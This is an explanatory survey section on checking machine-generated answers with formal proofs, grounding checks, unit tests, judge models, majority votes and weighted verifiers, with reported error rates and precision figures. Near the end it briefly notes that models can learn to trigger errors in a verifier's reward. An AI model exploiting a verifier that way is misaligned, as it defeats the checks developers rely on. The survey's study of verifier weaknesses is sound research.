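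When a proof written in a formal language such as Lean passes its checker, it establishes the formal statement, unless the checker has a bug. Brown and colleagues used Lean to check attempts at 130 mathematics problems and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct with many samples could beat a single attempt by GPT-4o. This coverage figure is also a realistic accuracy figure, because a user with the formal statement can run the same checker.

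In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude completed the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes 11 days of largely autonomous work that produced 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original 129-page proof took months to verify by hand, and nobody could check 13 million lines that way.

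Software is the other main use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs as 180 million lines. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A proof can cover every input, so it can rule out crashes, which this kind of testing cannot do. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

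These projects show how much machine-written work people can accept when a computer checks it. They do not measure the effect of repeated sampling, because a model that works for days on one proof can revise it and build on earlier steps. They also have no before-and-after accuracy figures to compare with those for SQL or Blocksworld.

The library proofs also have limits, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists. They cover only 239 entry points into the libraries and inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026)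 reported a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux, from a project that combines frontier models with expert guidance.

A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. The month-abbreviating program from the first section could be proved never to crash even if it abbreviated September wrongly. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. In one case they discuss, an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software toolkit into Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run does not yet establish that the code is correct. They write that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove.

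Checking that a formal statement matches the intended one is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement fits on one line and any mathematician can compare it with the original. It is much harder for a large program, whose specification may be long, incomplete or written by the same model that wrote the proof.

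## What does a grounding check add, and what does it leave unchecked?

A *grounding check* tests whether given documents, data or surroundings support an answer. It can be used when a question has no unit tests or formal statement to prove, which is the case for most questions. For example, an answer about a company's refund policy can be compared with the policy document, and a robot's plan for putting away a mug can be compared with the kitchen it is standing in. The check can catch statements that the generator invented (hallucinations), but it doesn't test whether the source is right.

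### What the check compares

Many systems search a collection for relevant passages and give them to the generator along with the question, which researchers call retrieval-augmented generation. The same passages can then serve as the source for the check. There are four common ways to compare an answer with them:

- **Text matching** counts how many of the answer's words appear in the source.
- **Embedding similarity** converts both texts into lists of numbers (embeddings), which are close together when the texts are about similar things, and measures the distance.
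- **An entailment model** is a trained classifier that estimates the probability that one text follows from another.
- **A judge model** is a general language model that reads both texts and answers a question such as whether the source supports the answer.

A long answer can be partly supported, so many systems split it into claims, each a single factual statement, and check them separately.

A grounding check compares the answer with what a machine can perceive and do. If the answer is for a robot to put a mug in the cabinet, the robot can test whether it sees a cabinet and can pick up the mug.

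### Supported and true are different things

Suppose a museum has moved its closing time from 5 pm to 6 pm, but the system's only source is last year's leaflet. A flawless grounding check accepts the false answer "5 pm" because the leaflet supports it, and rejects the true answer "6 pm". It also rejects true answers about anything the leaflet leaves out, such as a new free evening.

Even if a grounding check never misjudges support, its true acceptance rate t is only the share of correct answers that the source supports, and its false acceptance rate f is the share of wrong answers that the source supports. More tries don't help if the source says the museum closes at 5 pm when it actually closes at 6 pm. The system will reject "6 pm" every time and return "5 pm" as soon as the generator produces it.

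*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a false medical claim that passes a grounding check: "Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections." Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness, in these children. The retrieved passages didn't mention the syndrome, and the entailment model gave the claim a 0.93 probability of following from them.

A grounding check can reject true claims. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports an audit of such a check. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with passages from European guidelines. The team examined all 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had flagged as contradicted. Only 284 (47%) contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 agreed with them,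 so GPT-4.1-mini had misjudged the passages. The remaining 87 failed because the source was limited, with 50 correct according to some other source and 37 following a different edition of a guideline.

One remedy is to add a second source. Ji and colleagues combined the entailment score with a score from a database of medical relations, using a weighted average of log-odds:

logit(P) = β × logit(text score) + (1 − β) × logit(database score), where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x))

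The aspirin claim scored 0.05 on the database. The combined score was 0.18, so the system rejected the claim.

A check against a database can also give a true claim a low score because the database lacks the relevant entry. Ji and colleagues compared two databases, one covering 62.7% of the pairs of medical terms in the claims and the other 94.2%. Adding the first raised the share of claims the system marked as contradicted from 29.2% to 34.2%, while adding the second lowered it to 25.2%. These are the system's own verdicts, so a lower rate doesn't prove that the check is better.

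The team attributes the difference to coverage, but the comparison doesn't isolate coverage because the databases also hold different kinds of information. In addition, the team consulted the larger database only when the text score was above 0.7 and the database score was below 0.3. Without that rule, the contradiction rate was slightly higher with the larger database than with the text check alone, on average across the results for individual generators. The rule for when to trust the database therefore seems to matter at least as much as its size. *MedRAGChecker* only evaluates answers and does not generate new ones.

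### How well the checks separate grounded answers from ungrounded ones

Embedding similarity can do well on an easy test and fail on a realistic one. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, combined embedding, entailment and word-level scores and set the threshold to catch about 95% of known hallucinations. When the wrong answers were right answers to other questions, the check caught 96% of them and flagged no faithful answers. But on HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT wrote plausible wrong answers, the threshold had to be so low to catch 95% of them that the check also flagged 100% of the faithful answers.

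The check rejected nearly all the HaluEval answers, both hallucinated and faithful. Loosening the threshold made it worse than no check, because it then accepted 19% of the hallucinated answers but only 10% of the faithful ones.

On HaluEval, Sinha also tried two stronger checks: a pair of entailment models working together and GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The experiment measured only detection, so the table uses the measured error rates in the formulas from the second section to estimate the results of using each check to select answers. These estimates assume that 30% of candidates are grounded and that the cap is five.

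| Check | Accepts grounded | Accepts ungrounded | Returns grounded | Returns ungrounded | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0% | 6% | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Two entailment models | 43% | 7% | 45% | 17% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 93% | 33% | 53% | 44% | 3% |

Sinha favours the judge because the entailment models flagged 57% of faithful answers. That is a good reason if the aim is to put warnings on finished answers. But a system that can generate another answer loses only one attempt when it rejects a grounded one. On Sinha's results, the entailment models would return far fewer ungrounded answers than the judge in such a system, but would abstain much more often. The samples were small (200 answers for the judge), and Sinha did not tune the judge to be stricter, so the ranking could easily change.

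Embeddings fail because a wrong answer can closely resemble its source. Sinha read 30 of the HaluEval hallucinations and found that 87% were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026), which also studied only detection, found the same weakness in RAGTruth, a collection of answers from six models in which people marked the unsupported passages. Shen measured AUROC, the chance that a check rates a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random grounded one. The embedding measures reached 0.556 to 0.589, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For GPT-4, hallucinated answers looked better supported than grounded ones, but the test set held only about six such answers because GPT-4 rarely hallucinated.

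Judge models do much better on the same collection. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-32B the full source and one claim at a time. They compared its verdicts on 6,921 claims with the human markings and found an AUROC of 0.881. At the threshold they used, the judge caught 86% of unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported.

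The second figure matters less for selection, which depends on the claims that pass. By the same counts, 96% of accepted claims were supported, compared with 83% of all claims before the check.

However, a longer answer is more likely to contain a claim that the judge wrongly rejects. The judge rejected 27% of supported claims. If those errors were independent, a fully supported answer with eight claims would have an 8% chance of passing on every claim. A system that required every claim to pass would have rejected 83.5% of the answers that people had marked as clean, because the judge flagged at least one claim in each. These answers may have been unusually hard to judge, since an earlier detector had already flagged them by mistake.

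### Discarding what fails

A false rejection matters less when the system is collecting facts and can leave a gap. Apple's ODKE+ reads web pages, mainly from Wikipedia, to fill in missing or outdated entries in a database. *ODKE+* (Khorshidi, Nikfarjam et al., 2025) gives Taylor Swift's height as an example. One model extracts "5 ft 11 in" from her page. The system turns this into a sentence, and a second model outputs yes or no depending on whether the page supports it. The system keeps only facts that get a yes, and it does not rerun the first model after a no.

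This check cut hallucinated extractions by 35%, so most still passed. A later step compares the values found for the same fact, prefers those that recur or come from more reliable extraction methods, and discards inconsistent ones. Khorshidi and colleagues credit that step with raising precision from 91% to 98.8%. The grounding check alone could not have raised precision that much, because even if all of the 9% of wrong facts were hallucinations, removing 35% of them would bring precision only to about 94%.

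The published figures cover only the facts that ODKE+ kept, not how many true facts the yes-or-no check discarded. An error in Wikipedia can also enter the database even if both models work perfectly.

### Drawing another answer

Chen, Li and Wang (2026), in *MemFlow*, describe a system that does try again. It helps a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer questions about long conversations or documents. The system retrieves some context, the model writes an answer, and a cascade of checks follows, with the cheapest first:

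1. Pattern rules reject an empty answer, a phrase such as "not found", or a marker that the model uses to give up.
2. Answers of six words or fewer, bare numbers, and "yes" or "no" pass without any further check.
3. For other answers, the same small model reads the question, the context and the answer, and replies yes or no on whether the context supports the answer. If its reply is unreadable, the system measures word overlap instead.
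4. After a rejection, the system retrieves context by another method, writes a new answer and checks it. If that fails too, it reports that it could not find reliable information.

This is rejection-based selection with a cap of two, except that the second candidate comes from different evidence.

Errors can pass most obviously at the second step, which accepts short answers, such as a wrong date or number of days, without comparing them with the context. Chen and colleagues defend this shortcut by saying that short extracted answers are almost always correct. But the system got only 46% of the timing questions right in LongMemEval, one of the three test sets, and the answers to those questions are often just a date or a number of days.

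The yes-or-no check has gaps as well. The same model writes and judges the answer, so it may misread the same sentence twice. It receives only the first 6,000 characters of the context, roughly 1,500 tokens, while the context for the document questions averaged 4,408 tokens, so the sentence that would confirm or refute an answer may be cut off. The word-overlap fallback has a very lenient threshold of 7%. And if retrieval returned the wrong passage, an answer that follows it faithfully passes.

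The full system answered 52.4% of 4,236 questions correctly, compared with 44.7% without the check and the retry. The new answers account for almost none of that gain. The system rejected its first answer on 14.9% of questions and returned a different one on 3.4%. Only 10.3% of those different answers were right, which is 15 correct answers, while a gain of 7.7 points is about 330.

Chen and colleagues attribute the rest to blocked answers and abstentions, which are correct when a question asks about something that never came up in the conversation. That explanation is plausible for one of the test sets, which includes 446 such questions, but less convincing for the ten-point gain on LongBench, where the questions come with documents that should contain the answers. Chen and colleagues do not report a separate abstention rate, so it is unclear how many of the other 47.6% of questions got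 a wrong answer and how many got none.

### Rewriting only the part that failed

For long answers, a system can keep the claims that pass and regenerate only those that fail. Mulakkayala and colleagues tried this on 916 RAGTruth answers. A smaller Qwen model rewrote each flagged claim, and the system then ran the judge on the new version and checked it for names, dates or numbers missing from the source. If the rewrite failed, the system tried a sentence copied from the source. If that failed too, it deleted the claim.

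One claim included a possible 15-year prison sentence, which the source mentioned, and an arrest date, which the source did not support. The rewrite dropped the date and kept the prison term. Of 3,014 flagged claims, 913 ended up with an accepted rewrite, 459 with text from the source, and 1,642 with neither.

Deleting every flagged claim left fewer answers with unsupported content than rewriting did, according to all three judge models. By the Qwen judge's scores, deletion reduced the share of such answers by 39 percentage points and rewriting reduced it by 28. Rewriting preserved 80% of the text, while deletion preserved 64%. The absolute shares are unreliable, since the judges' estimates of the share after rewriting ranged from 65% to 98%.

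In the cardiology experiment, GPT-5.4 rewrote flagged claims up to three times, and the system always returned an answer. Masimov and colleagues found genuine errors in 1.7% of the final answers. That figure counts only claims the verifier still flagged at the end, not errors it had accepted. A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts, and the results imply that about 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. That would be around 450 wrong claims across 1,920 answers, though the estimate ranges from 95 to 963.

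Rewriting also introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors still flagged at the end, often because the verifier had rejected a correct claim and GPT-5.4 had changed it. Drawing a fresh answer avoids this problem.

### Checking an answer against the surroundings

The clearest examples of a grounding check followed by another try come from robots. In *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2022) had a simulated robot learn to tidy an office kitchen. The robot queried GPT-3 up to ten times per object to get three different answers about where the object should go. It then offered these to a person, starting with the one GPT-3 had given the highest probability. For a glass in the dish rack, the robot first suggested putting the glass in the dishwasher and turning the dishwasher on, which the person rejected. The person accepted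 the second suggestion, which was to put the glass in the cupboard.

Here the person is the verifier and has to reject every bad suggestion, including ones that the robot could have ruled out itself. Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, moved that part of the work to the robot. It simulates what would happen if it acted on each suggestion and tests three things:

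- It can parse the sentence and knows all the words.
- It can see every object that the sentence mentions.
- It can do what the sentence requires, such as gripping the object it has to move.

When a suggestion fails, the robot sends the language model the reason, for example "Cannot see a cabinet", and gets new suggestions. GPT-4 then chooses among those that passed, so the method does not strictly return the first suggestion that passes.

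Without human help, the robot put 77% to 94% of objects where the user wanted them, depending on the task. The earlier method, which used GPT-3's most probable suggestion without these tests, managed 35% to 66%. The new system also searched more widely for suggestions and used GPT-4 to choose, so the tests don't account for the whole improvement. The completion rate does not distinguish abstention from error, since an object the robot never moved counts the same as one it put in the wrong place.

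The robot's tests can pass a wrong suggestion. The robot can see the dishwasher, reach it and put the glass from the dish rack inside, so that suggestion would pass all three tests, even though the glass is already clean. The tests also don't cover the user's preferences, such as whether cereal belongs in the cupboard or the pantry. When a person could accept or reject the robot's choice before it acted, and name the right place if every suggestion was wrong, completion reached 100%. The person also needed 52% to 68% fewer words than with the earlier method, because they mostly answered yes or no.

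## What happens when the verifier accepts wrong answers?

A false acceptance ends the search even if the next candidate would have been correct, and raising the cap doesn't prevent this. In the running example, with p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, accuracy levels off at 79%, the precision of acceptance.

### The accuracy ceiling

On a single question, allowing more tries makes the system more likely to accept an answer, but it doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be right. Once the system is almost certain to accept something, more tries have almost no further benefit.

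Hard questions need a much stricter verifier than easy ones. Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct, and f the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong candidate. Even if the verifier accepts every correct candidate, f must be at most p/(9(1 − p)) for a precision of 90%. That limit is 11% when p = 0.5 but only 0.6% when p = 0.05, and the questions with low p are the ones that most need extra tries.

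The ceiling matters little when the cap on tries is small. Iyengar proves that with a cap of N, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N times the average f. If f averages 1% and the cap is five, the loss is at most five percentage points. With a large cap, accuracy gets close to the ceiling quickly. If t and f are both at least 10% on every question, 20 tries bring accuracy within 12% of its final value.

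### Weaker generators have lower ceilings

Stroebl and colleagues tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by trying many times. They used two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, with each set's original unit tests as the verifier. They then checked whether the accepted programs were right by running the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which cover the same problems. They collected at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval problem, and 50 for each MBPP problem.

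They then calculated how often a program that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones. This is the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited tries, and it rose roughly linearly with single-try accuracy across several model families. For some models, even unlimited tries would have left accuracy below what GPT-4o reached on one try.

The SWE-bench result in the third section, where five attempts by a cheaper model beat one by GPT-4o, doesn't contradict this, because false acceptances counted as successes there. Stroebl and colleagues wouldn't have found their gap either if they had graded with the original tests.

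Much of the effect came from problems whose tests were poor. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were right. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other accepted programs failed on an empty list or were too slow on large inputs.

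The experiment has several limits:

- It covers only short programming exercises and models from 2024 or earlier, and the team did not check whether the models had seen the tests in training.
- People wrote the tests. A user with a new problem would often have to rely on tests written by a model, which may make different errors.
- The main estimates leave out problems for which no program passed. For the weakest model, Command Light, this was a substantial share of HumanEval even after 1,000 tries per problem.
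- The extended tests can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cite an inspection of programs that passed MBPP's original tests but failed extended ones. Only about half were actually wrong, so the true ceilings may be higher than the measured ones.

Iyengar reanalyzed the same data and found an apparently opposite result. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The rate almost always rose with model strength across 17 models, and MBPP and CodeContests showed a similar pattern.

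Iyengar calls this a replication but measured a different rate from Stroebl and colleagues. Their "false positive rate" is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar's is f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Both results can be true because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs, but the tests accept a larger share of them. For example, if the tests accept every correct program, a weak model with p = 0.1 and f = 1.5% has a precision of 88%, while a strong one with p = 0.9 and f = 31% has a precision of 97%.

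For verifiers that give a score, Iyengar traced the link between f and model strength to the passing threshold. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, on the 500 math problems of MATH-500. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than wrong answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, only nine of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about the number expected by chance. The reward models had given the larger model's answers higher scores overall, whether right or wrong.

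A developer who switches to a stronger generator can therefore correct a reward model by using some labelled answers to reset its threshold. Unit tests have no threshold, so the developer can only write better tests or accept the higher f.

### Late acceptances are less reliable

Across a set of questions, precision falls with each try because later tries are mostly on hard questions, as explained in the second section.

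Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1). The model's chance of sampling a correct answer is 60% on half the questions (p = 0.6) and 2% on the other half (p = 0.02). Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is then 93% on the easier questions and 16% on the harder ones.

| Try | Hard questions among those still open | Accepted answers that are right |
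|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 68% | 70% |
| 3 | 82% | 57% |
| 4 | 90% | 43% |
| 5 | 95% | 31% |

An answer accepted on the fourth try is more likely to be wrong than right, even though the verifier is as strict as before. Without a cap on tries, the system would eventually answer every question and be right on 54% of them, the average of the two precisions. Putting the average p of 0.31 into the precision formula would give 80%, which is correct only for answers accepted on the first try.

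Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Mining or Synthesis?* when people re-graded math solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one accepted and one rejected solution.

| Attempts needed | Wrong, according to people | Wrong, according to a 32B reasoning model | Wrong, according to Qwen2.5-72B |
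|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% | 7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24% | 13% |

The error rate rose with the number of attempts under both human and model grading, but the models found far fewer errors than the people did. A developer who used a model to audit accepted answers would therefore have underestimated the error rate. The human figures may include more than wrong final answers, since Rao and colleagues are also concerned about "lucky guesses" that reach the right answer through broken reasoning.

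The decline matters more when a wrong answer does harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave the system 1 point for a correct program, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for an accepted wrong program. With a penalty of c, another try is worthwhile only if an answer accepted on that try would be right with probability above c/(1 + c). In the example above, the best cap is three tries when the penalty is 1, one try when it is 4, and zero when it is 8.

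They measured this on HumanEval by shuffling each model's 200 programs per problem 1,000 times and averaging the score at each cap on the number of tries. With a penalty of 4, the best cap was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. Across their experiments, the best cap was often below ten, even though they treated computation as free. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to use the model.

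In a simplified version of their model, reliability can fall quickly with each try. They used measurements from Llama 3.1 8B to divide problems into easy and hard ones. Easy problems made up 58% of the total and had p = 0.87, while hard ones had p = 0.13. The tests accepted every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. An accepted program would then be right 84% of the time on the first try, 58% on the second and 42% on the third.

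The decline was much more gradual for some models, including the Code Llama family, so their best cap was much higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their results therefore do not establish a universal limit of ten tries, but they support measuring the decline for each combination of generator and verifier.

### Measured false acceptance rates

False acceptance rates vary widely between verifiers. Most of the figures below come from the review by Gupta and Joshi, and those for the pool of eight judges come from Iyengar. The last column shows the precision calculated with the formula for a question with p = 0.3.

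| Verifier and task | Correct accepted (t) | Wrong accepted (f) | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on deliberately corrupted answers | 61% | 2% | 93% |
| Weak judge model, on medical grading criteria | 93% | 10% | 80% |
| Weak judge model, on science grading criteria | 96% | 20% | 67% |
| Language-model verifier, on MATH-500 | 84% | 34% | 52% |
| One judge picked at random from eight, on MATH-500 | 93% | 51% | 44% |

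The rows can't be used to rank the verifiers because the tasks differ. Corrupted answers may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes, and the medical and science judges assessed individual criteria instead of whole answers. Many of the verifiers in the review are also given a reference answer, because developers use them to train models on questions with known answers. A verifier that selects answers for a user has no reference answer, so these figures may overstate how well it would perform.

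AceMath has the highest ceiling even though it rejects the most correct answers. It accepts 61% of correct answers (t) and only 2% of wrong ones (f), and the low f matters more for selection as long as the cap allows enough tries.

A verifier's false acceptance rate measured with one generator may not apply to another. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers whose rate rose from 32% to 83% as the generator became stronger. Iyengar found the same trend for unit tests. Gupta and Joshi also report that some judges accept empty or formulaic answers, which a test on ordinary wrong answers would not reveal.

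### Stronger tests

The most direct remedy is a test that catches more mistakes. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a gap in the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues whose tests come from the developers' own fixes. One issue concerns `escape()`, a function in the web framework Django. The developers' test checks the output of `escape()` but never runs `urlize()`, another function that the change affects. A patch can therefore fix the visible problem, leave `urlize()` broken and still pass every test.

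*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes an automatic way to find such gaps, in two stages:

1. The system traces which parts of the code the correct patch affects and writes tests that run those parts.
2. It writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or about 20%. If those rejections were right, the original tests had a precision of at most about 80% on these patches.

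Before the main evaluation, the researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that were too strict because they depended on details of the developers' own patch. They revised or removed those tests, but a rejection still doesn't prove that a patch was wrong.

The method also starts from a correct patch, which a developer with an unsolved bug doesn't have, so it is better suited to repairing benchmarks than to choosing among candidates. Model-written tests could be used instead, but their quality varies. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 62% of the tests that a model wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference patch.

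### Repeated judging

When there is no test to strengthen, a system can require two judges to accept an answer. Suppose each judge has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. If their errors are independent, 81% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones pass both. With p = 0.3, precision rises from 79% to 97%. But if the judges always make the same errors, precision stays at 79%.

Real judges often accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers that eight judge models had checked. A third of the answers were accepted by at least six judges. That share would be about 15% if each judge independently accepted wrong answers at the average rate of 51%.

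Taking a majority of several verdicts strengthens whatever most judges already believe. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that one verdict accepts, and let T_k and F_k be the shares that a majority of k verdicts accepts. Iyengar proves that, for a given question, the majority has lower precision than a single verdict exactly when

F_k/F₁ > T_k/T₁

In other words, precision falls when the majority increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances.

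In one of Iyengar's examples, taking the majority of many verdicts lowers precision. Suppose 60% of wrong answers are deceptive and have a 75% chance of passing each check, while the other 40% have a 5% chance. A single verdict accepts 47% of wrong answers. The majority of many verdicts accepts nearly all the deceptive answers and almost none of the others, so f, the share of wrong answers accepted, rises to 60%. If 90% of correct answers always pass and 10% never do, t, the share of correct answers accepted, stays at 90%. When 40% of answers are correct (p = 0.4), precision falls from 56% to 50%.

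Precision can rise even when false acceptances increase. If every correct answer has a 60% chance of passing each check, the majority vote eventually accepts all of them. Precision then rises from 46% to 53%, even though f also rises from 47% to 60%.

On MATH-500, using a majority vote of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. In relative terms, false acceptances grew by 5.2% and true acceptances by 2.6%. False acceptances also grew proportionally more on 61% of the individual problems, but the effects mostly cancelled out, and the success rate changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

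On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions from the second section, the majority accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. Precision rose on 86% of the questions and averaged 64%, up from 57%. Whether repeated judging is worth the extra model calls therefore depends on the questions, and a developer can find out only by testing the judges on answers already known to be right or wrong.

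Using judges from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies pairs of sentences and asked how they were logically related. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that k judges are worth as

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.39, this gives 2.2 votes, and adding similar judges forever would never bring it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

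The nine-judge majority scored 72.0% on the main dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge scored 6.5 and 2.5 points higher than the majority. The comparison slightly favours the single judge because Kohli identified the best one after seeing the results, whereas a developer would have to choose in advance.

More capable judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two responses. The three models were right about 92% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for judges, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. By Kohli's formula, they were worth only 1.4 independent votes.

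Adding weaker judges increased the number of effective votes without reliably improving accuracy. On RewardBench, a group of 11 strong and weak models had 3.8 effective votes, but its majority scored 91.5%, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, the larger group did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%. The number of effective votes measures how much the judges' errors overlap, so a developer cannot use it alone to predict which group will choose best.

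### Weighting the verifiers

A majority vote gives a poor verifier's vote the same weight as a good one's. With enough labelled answers, a developer could measure each verifier's accuracy and weight its vote accordingly. Two recent methods estimate the weights with few labels or none.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) combines up to 33 reward and judge models in a system called Weaver. Weaver converts their scores to accept-or-reject verdicts, drops the least useful verifiers and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each candidate answer is correct. It needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate how often the generator is right.

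Agreement can reveal accuracy because independent verifiers have little reason to agree except that they are both responding to the truth. If their errors are independent, the covariance between verifiers i and j (a measure of how much their verdicts rise and fall together) equals u_i × u_j, where u is larger for a more accurate verifier. Three verifiers are then enough to solve for each u:

u₁² = (covariance of 1 and 2) × (covariance of 1 and 3)/(covariance of 2 and 3)

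The formula overestimates the accuracy of verifiers 1 and 2 if they accept the same wrong answers, because shared errors also increase their covariance.

Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tried to reduce this problem without using any labels. Their method adjusts the threshold at which each verifier's score counts as a pass, so that the verdicts behave as much like independent ones as possible. It then estimates the verifiers' accuracies and fits the weights. The adjustment matters because an earlier method that assumed independence without it did worse than a plain average of the scores in seven of ten tests.

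To compare the methods, Lee and colleagues had each one choose an answer from 100 candidates, or from 50 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Llama 3.3 70B generated the candidates for the first three sets, and Gemini 3 Pro generated them for the last.

| Questions | Random candidate | Plain average | Weaver | FUSE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 42.3% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 64.4% | 75.3% |
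| MATH-500 | 78.0% | 92.4% | 93.4% | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 87.0% | 90.2% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1% | 51.4% | 51.2% | 54.3% | 100% |

Coverage is 100% in the last row because the team removed every question that Gemini never got right. Even so, the best method beat a random choice by only two points, and averaging the verifiers did slightly worse than picking at random. The verifiers helped least on the hardest questions.

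Weighting is also unnecessary when the verifiers are about equally good and nearly independent. Lee and colleagues found this on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, where FUSE and the plain average both scored 63.8%, compared with 53.3% for picking a candidate at random.

The evidence for Weaver is inconsistent. Lee and colleagues measured 66.4% for it on the full GPQA set. Iyengar used scores that Weaver's developers had released and got about 43%, less than with a single judge call. The two analyses used different numbers of candidates, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

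All these experiments scored every candidate before choosing one. To use a combined score for rejection-based selection, a developer would have to learn the weights from earlier questions and set a passing threshold in advance. FUSE can also fit its weights to a single question, but only after the generator has produced many candidates for it, which removes the advantage of stopping early.

### Accepted answers as training data

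A false acceptance can do further harm if a developer trains a model on the accepted answers, because the model then learns from wrong answers labelled as right. More sampling adds answers to difficult problems, but Rao and colleagues found that those answers are the most likely to be wrong. In their experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of samples per problem from 2 to 16 increased the number of training pairs from 5,246 to 16,241, but the trained model's average score on five math benchmarks fell from 21.7% to 20.7%. False acceptances may not be the only cause, since the team argues that rare solutions are harder to learn from even when they are correct. Reinforcement learning, a related method, uses the verifier's verdict directly as the reward. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that random errors in the reward mostly slow learning, whereas errors that the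 model can learn to trigger may stop its progress or make its accuracy collapse.

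## What happens when the verifier is too strict?

A verifier that rejects some of the correct answers to a question only slows the search down, but one that rejects all of them makes the question impossible to answer.

### Random and systematic rejection

Suppose a verifier accepts no wrong answers but rejects half of the correct ones at random. With p = 0.3, each try has a 15% chance of success instead of 30%, so the system needs eleven tries to match the 83% success rate it would reach in five with a perfect verifier. If the cap stays at five tries, the system abstains more often, but every answer it returns is still correct.

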